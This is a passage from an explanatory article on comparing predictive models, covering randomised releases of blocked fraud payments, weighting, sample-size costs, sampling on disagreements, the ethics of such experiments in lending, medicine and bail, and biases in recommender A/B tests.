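The model's precision is about 80%, since 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments were fraudulent. Its recall is about 89%, because it would have stopped 80,000 of an estimated 90,000 frauds.

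### Why high scores get fewer releases

A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so the company loses more and learns less by releasing it than by releasing one that scores 51. Manapat therefore recommends lowering the chance of release as the score rises, perhaps to one in 10,000 for the highest scores. Each payment's weight is then 1 divided by its chance of release. The table follows another of Manapat's examples and leaves out payments that stayed blocked.

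| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

The company can use these records to test any threshold. A model that blocks every payment scoring above 50 has a precision of 5/9, or 56%, and a recall of 5/6, or 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 lets the legitimate payment through, so precision rises to 100% and recall stays the same. Lowering it to 40 catches both frauds, with a precision of 60%. To test a challenger, the company replaces the old scores with the challenger's and keeps the weights. It can therefore use one set of releases to test any number of models, whereas an A/B test compares only a few.

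Rare releases make the estimates unstable. When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window. Payment attempts also aren't independent, because a fraudster whose card fails will often try again. Manapat therefore suggests releasing or blocking a whole checkout session at once.

A release rate that falls as the incumbent's score rises also works better for monitoring the incumbent than for judging a challenger. Suppose a challenger gives low scores to a group of payments that the incumbent scores at 95. The outcomes of those payments could show which model is better, but the company would release almost none of them.

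### What a comparison costs

The expected loss from random releases is

payments blocked × release rate × share fraudulent × average loss per fraud

If a fraud costs $50 on average, releasing 5% of the 100,000 blocked payments in Manapat's example would cost $200,000, because 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments would be fraudulent. Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately lets through $10,000 of fraud a month. That would allow 250 releases, of which 200 would be fraudulent.

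The number of releases needed depends on how far apart the models are. Let Δ be the average loss difference and Var(d) the variance of the difference from case to case. For an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

n = 7.85 × Var(d) / Δ²

Suppose a challenger would let through 10,000 of the 100,000 payments that the incumbent blocks, and the two models make the same decision on every other payment. Of those 10,000 payments, 6,000 are legitimate and 4,000 are fraudulent. If both kinds of error count equally, the challenger makes 2,000 fewer errors, a lead of 2 percentage points among the blocked payments. The company could release a random sample of all the blocked payments, or only of the 10,000 on which the models differ.

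| | All blocked payments | Disputed payments only |
|---|---|---|
| Releases needed | 1,950 | 190 |
| Share fraudulent | 80% | 40% |
| Expected frauds | 1,560 | 76 |
| Expected loss | $78,000 | $3,800 |

A sample of all blocked payments wastes nine releases in ten on payments that both models would block, most of which are frauds. If the challenger led by 1 point instead of 2, the company would need to release about 780 disputed payments to detect the lead, at a cost of about $17,500.

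The company can save more by releasing riskier disputed payments less often. For a fixed budget, the comparison is most precise when the chance of release is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the expected loss. A disputed payment with nine times the expected loss of another would then be a third as likely to be released.

### Sampling where models disagree

Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, worked out the best way to choose cases when each label costs the same. A case's chance of selection should be proportional to the typical size of d − Δ for cases like it, which is the square root of the average of (d − Δ)². For yes-or-no predictions, this comes close to sampling only where the models disagree. For probabilities, the loss difference under squared error is

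(f₁ − y)² − (f₂ − y)² = (f₁ − f₂)(f₁ + f₂ − 2y)

so cases where the two forecasts, f₁ and f₂, are far apart deserve more labels. In tests on spam filtering and two numerical prediction tasks, choosing cases this way saved between 70% and 90% of the labels needed to identify the better of two models. Simpler rules based only on the difference between the predictions did almost as well.

The number of labels a company can avoid collecting depends on how often the models disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proves that if two models disagree on a share ρ of cases, the number of labels needed is proportional to ρ² when an analyst samples only disagreements, and to ρ when the analyst samples without regard to them. At a disagreement rate of 10%, sampling only disagreements therefore requires a tenth as many labels, as in the payments example. Balachandran tested a method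 based on this result on 785 pairs of old and updated models. In 56% of the tests of harmless updates, the method needed no labels because the models disagreed too rarely for the update to do much damage. When it needed labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for random sampling.

The method also lets a company look at the results as often as it likes. An ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so a team that looks every day and stops at the first significant result will declare too many false winners. Balachandran uses intervals wide enough to stay valid at every look. This guarantee holds only if the cases don't change over time and the decision to check a case never depends on its outcome. For instance, if a bank investigates a payment because a customer has complained about it, that payment can't count as part of the random sample.

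A sample of disagreements suits only one pair of models, because the next challenger may disagree with the incumbent about different payments. A company that expects many challengers should keep a low release rate for all blocked payments and a higher one for those the current models disagree about. The sample also can't determine which model is better on measures that depend on the order of the scores. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* found that determining the winner on one such measure took more than half of all the labels on average.

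### Who bears the cost

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the shop that made the sale usually loses the money. A payments company that releases suspicious payments to improve its own model should therefore reimburse the shops for any resulting losses.

A lender bears the losses from its own experiment, and they can be large. At Kreditech, about 1,300 of the 1,967 unscored loans (66%) went bad. The experiment can also harm borrowers, since those who default may face debt collectors and have trouble borrowing again.

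Some rejected applicants are good risks. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a South African lender that gave loans to randomly selected applicants it had previously rejected. The borrowers had more work and less hunger and poverty than those who got no loan, even though the interest rate was 200% a year, according to one summary of the paper. The loans also appeared to be profitable. The experiment covered only applicants near the lender's cut-off, so it is good evidence for judging a challenger model that would move the cut-off slightly, but weak evidence for judging one that would approve people far below it.

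In medicine, the acceptable amount of randomness depends on what the patient might lose. Corbin and colleagues simulated withholding 5% of a model's alerts, but those alerts told doctors to skip a blood test, so withholding them would lead to a few unnecessary tests. Withholding sepsis alarms could harm patients. In the earlier example, the incumbent flagged 160 patients, of whom 80 were in danger, and treatment saved half of those 80. Withholding 5% of the alarms would leave eight patients without a warning, and about two of them would deteriorate when treatment could have prevented it. No hospital should do this once it knows that the alarm works. It could instead test a random sample of patients whom the alarm did not flag, which adds care and shows how many cases the alarm misses. The hospital would still not learn what would have happened to treated patients without treatment.

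Randomising bail decisions is harder still to justify, because jailing people at random to evaluate a model would be plainly unjust, and releasing dangerous defendants at random would put others at risk without their consent. Courts can instead use existing differences between judges.

### What an A/B test adds

Random releases show how individual payments would have turned out, but not whether customers would come back more often or whether a new model would slow down the checkout page. An A/B test measures both directly, and works even if a company has never recorded its selection probabilities.

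The disadvantage of live tests is that they are slow. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* that a logged test takes an hour or two, while an A/B test takes weeks. A/B tests take this long because Airbnb's guests travel only about twice a year, often search for days before they book, and respond only slightly to most improvements.

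Airbnb therefore added a faster live test, called interleaving, between the two. Amazon has also used it to compare search rankers. The software takes the next unused home from each ranker's list. If the homes differ, it shows both in random order and credits any booking to the ranker that suggested the home. If they are the same, it shows the home once and credits neither ranker, so only disagreements count, as in the payments example. Zhang and colleagues found that interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test with similar statistical power. A related method, which also works out what each ranker would have shown, needed as little as a hundredth. Airbnb uses both methods to choose candidates for A/B tests and still bases its final decision on the A/B results.

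### When both groups train on the same data

An A/B test is a fair comparison only if one group's model doesn't affect the other group's results. Recommenders often break this condition because both models keep learning during the test, usually from everyone's clicks.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found evidence of this in a large live test. Some countries got a new model that promoted recently published content, while others kept the old one. Among the countries that kept the old model, people engaged more with the promoted content where their tastes had previously overlapped with those of people in the countries that got the new model. The old model had apparently learned from the new model's users, so the countries that kept it no longer showed what would have happened without the new model.

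Sharing data between the models in an A/B test can reverse the result. Suppose a site has two videos, one that 20% of viewers click on and one that 10% do. A first recommender always shows whichever video has done better so far. On its own, it settles on the worse video half the time, so its average click rate is 15%. A second recommender shows the better video 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise, for an average of 19.5%. If they share data in an A/B test, the first learns from the second's random picks which video is better and gets 20%, so it wins the test even though it would do worse alone.

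Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove for a broad class of algorithms that sharing data can make the worse algorithm look better than its rival if it fails because it experiments too little. Sharing does not change the order if the worse algorithm fails because it experiments too much. They propose checking for a wrong choice during a gradual rollout. If results across all users get worse as the apparent winner serves a larger share of them, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm. A company would have to rule out other reasons for the decline, such as a seasonal drop in demand.

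Separating the training data removes the shared learning but leaves each model with less data. Brennan and colleagues point out that this may hurt one model more than the other, especially if the groups differ in size. Using two groups of equal size, and leaving everyone else out of the comparison, reduces this problem. A company can also assign whole clusters of similar users to one model, but this works only to the extent that users in different clusters don't influence each other's recommendations. Splitting the catalogue as well as the users isolates the models further, but each then has fewer items to recommend.

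### Small trials and full launches

Even with separate data, a challenger that serves 5% of users works in a setting that the incumbent still shapes. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, a paper from the games platform Roblox, define the resulting bias as

the difference measured in the test − the difference between launching each model to everyone

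The bias often favours the model already in use. Game makers won't redesign their games for a model that few players see, and a small test group may have too few players for a new multiplayer game.

Zheng and Zhao describe a new thumbnail format that made no significant difference in A/B tests before either phase of its launch. Results improved after both phases, and creators may have updated their pictures to suit the format. Several changes to ranking models also showed small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. Luck would produce the opposite pattern, because a change launched after a lucky test usually does less well later. But Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and two chosen examples can't show how common the problem is. They recommend a stage at which half of users get each model, to see whether the challenger's lead grows with its share of users.

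Competition for a shared budget can favour the challenger instead. Suppose an advertiser will pay for 1,000 clicks a day, and either model could deliver all of them if it served every user. In an A/B test, the challenger uses up the budget faster and gets 600 clicks, leaving 400 for the incumbent. The challenger appears to be 50% better, but launching it to every user would still bring only 1,000 clicks a day.

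*Impression Share Prediction* (Malmir, Nassif and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of competition at Meta, where all the models in a test draw on the same advertising campaigns. It also explains how a model that predicts clicks more accurately can still do harm. For example, the model may show more adverts aimed at video views and fewer aimed at purchases, which could be worth more. Ordinary logged measures don't reveal this shift, so the researchers tried to forecast each model's mix of adverts over the next 24 hours.

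The data covered about five weeks and 150 models. For models that had appeared in the training data, the forecasts had 49% less error than always predicting the average mix. In a new model's first hour, the same method did 20.5% worse than the average mix, because the state of the campaigns still reflected the previous model. A neural network that also used the past two hours of campaign activity did 22.1% better. The average mix is an easy standard to beat, though, and a forecast that assumed no change from the day before might have been harder. The forecasts also used scores from the new model's first live traffic, so they don't yet show that the method works before a model goes live. They predict what happens in an A/B test, so they may not apply to a full launch.

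### Choosing which models to test live

Good candidates can score badly on the log, so a company needs another way to choose which ones to test live. In the Spotify paper *Model Selection for Production System via Automated Online Experiments* (2021), Dai, Chandar and colleagues propose using the results of each live trial to choose which candidate to test next.

The company first trains a model to predict how users will respond to any item and to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The model uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions are more uncertain for items unlike those in the data. Since the company knows which items each candidate would recommend, it can estimate every candidate's overall result and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then runs the candidate with the largest expected improvement over the best so far, adds the new responses to its data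 and repeats. A trial of one candidate also improves the estimates for others that would recommend similar items to similar users.

Dai and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In the first, they looked for the most accurate of 10,000 classifiers of handwritten or printed letters. After 20 trials of 200 cases each, the chosen classifier was on average 0.29 percentage points less accurate than the best one. The best of five other methods, which used doubly robust estimates to choose each trial, was 1.3 points short. A method that used only each trial's overall accuracy was 5.9 points short. In the second simulation, the Spotify method picked the best of ten film recommenders in every run, even after a single trial.

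The film result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers simulated users by counting every missing rating as a dislike. The method also assumes that users respond immediately and that their responses don't depend on which model made the recommendation. It would therefore miss the benefit of a model whose recommendations gradually make people more likely to stay subscribed.

### Using logged estimates inside an A/B test

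An A/B test can also pick the wrong model by chance, because each model serves different people. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) reports one simulation in which comparing the two groups' average results picked the worse algorithm in 27.5% of trials. Inverse propensity scoring, using records from only one of the algorithms, picked the worse one in 9%.

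The reason lies in the variance of the difference between two estimates:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

In an A/B test, the two groups are independent, so the covariance between their estimates is zero. If one group happens to include more enthusiastic users, only its algorithm benefits. When both estimates come from the same records, an excess of enthusiastic users affects both and partly cancels out in the comparison. Propensity scoring estimated each algorithm's performance less precisely than the A/B test did, but compared the algorithms more reliably.

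Konishi and colleagues bring this advantage into the A/B test. If algorithm A shows an item with probability π_A and B shows it with probability π_B, they multiply the user's response by

(π_A − π_B) / (π_A + π_B)

The method averages the results within each group and adds the two averages. A positive total favours A. An item that both algorithms are equally likely to show gets a weight of zero, whichever group saw it. The weight is 1 for an item that only A would show and −1 for an item that only B would show. Because the weights stay between −1 and 1, the method avoids the huge weights of ordinary propensity scoring.

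In simulations based on KuaiRec, the new method needed 100 to 200 records to cut the rate of wrong choices to 5%, while the ordinary comparison needed 350 to 400. These tests were very small and each recommendation was a single video, so the saving may differ for long lists or large sites. The method also requires the company to be able to calculate how likely each algorithm was to show each item.

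The method works best for immediate responses. If a new recommender makes people more likely to return next month, the benefit may come from a whole series of recommendations, and weighting each one separately would miss part of it. The method reduces only chance error, so if the two groups share training data or an advertising budget, the comparison will be as biased as before.
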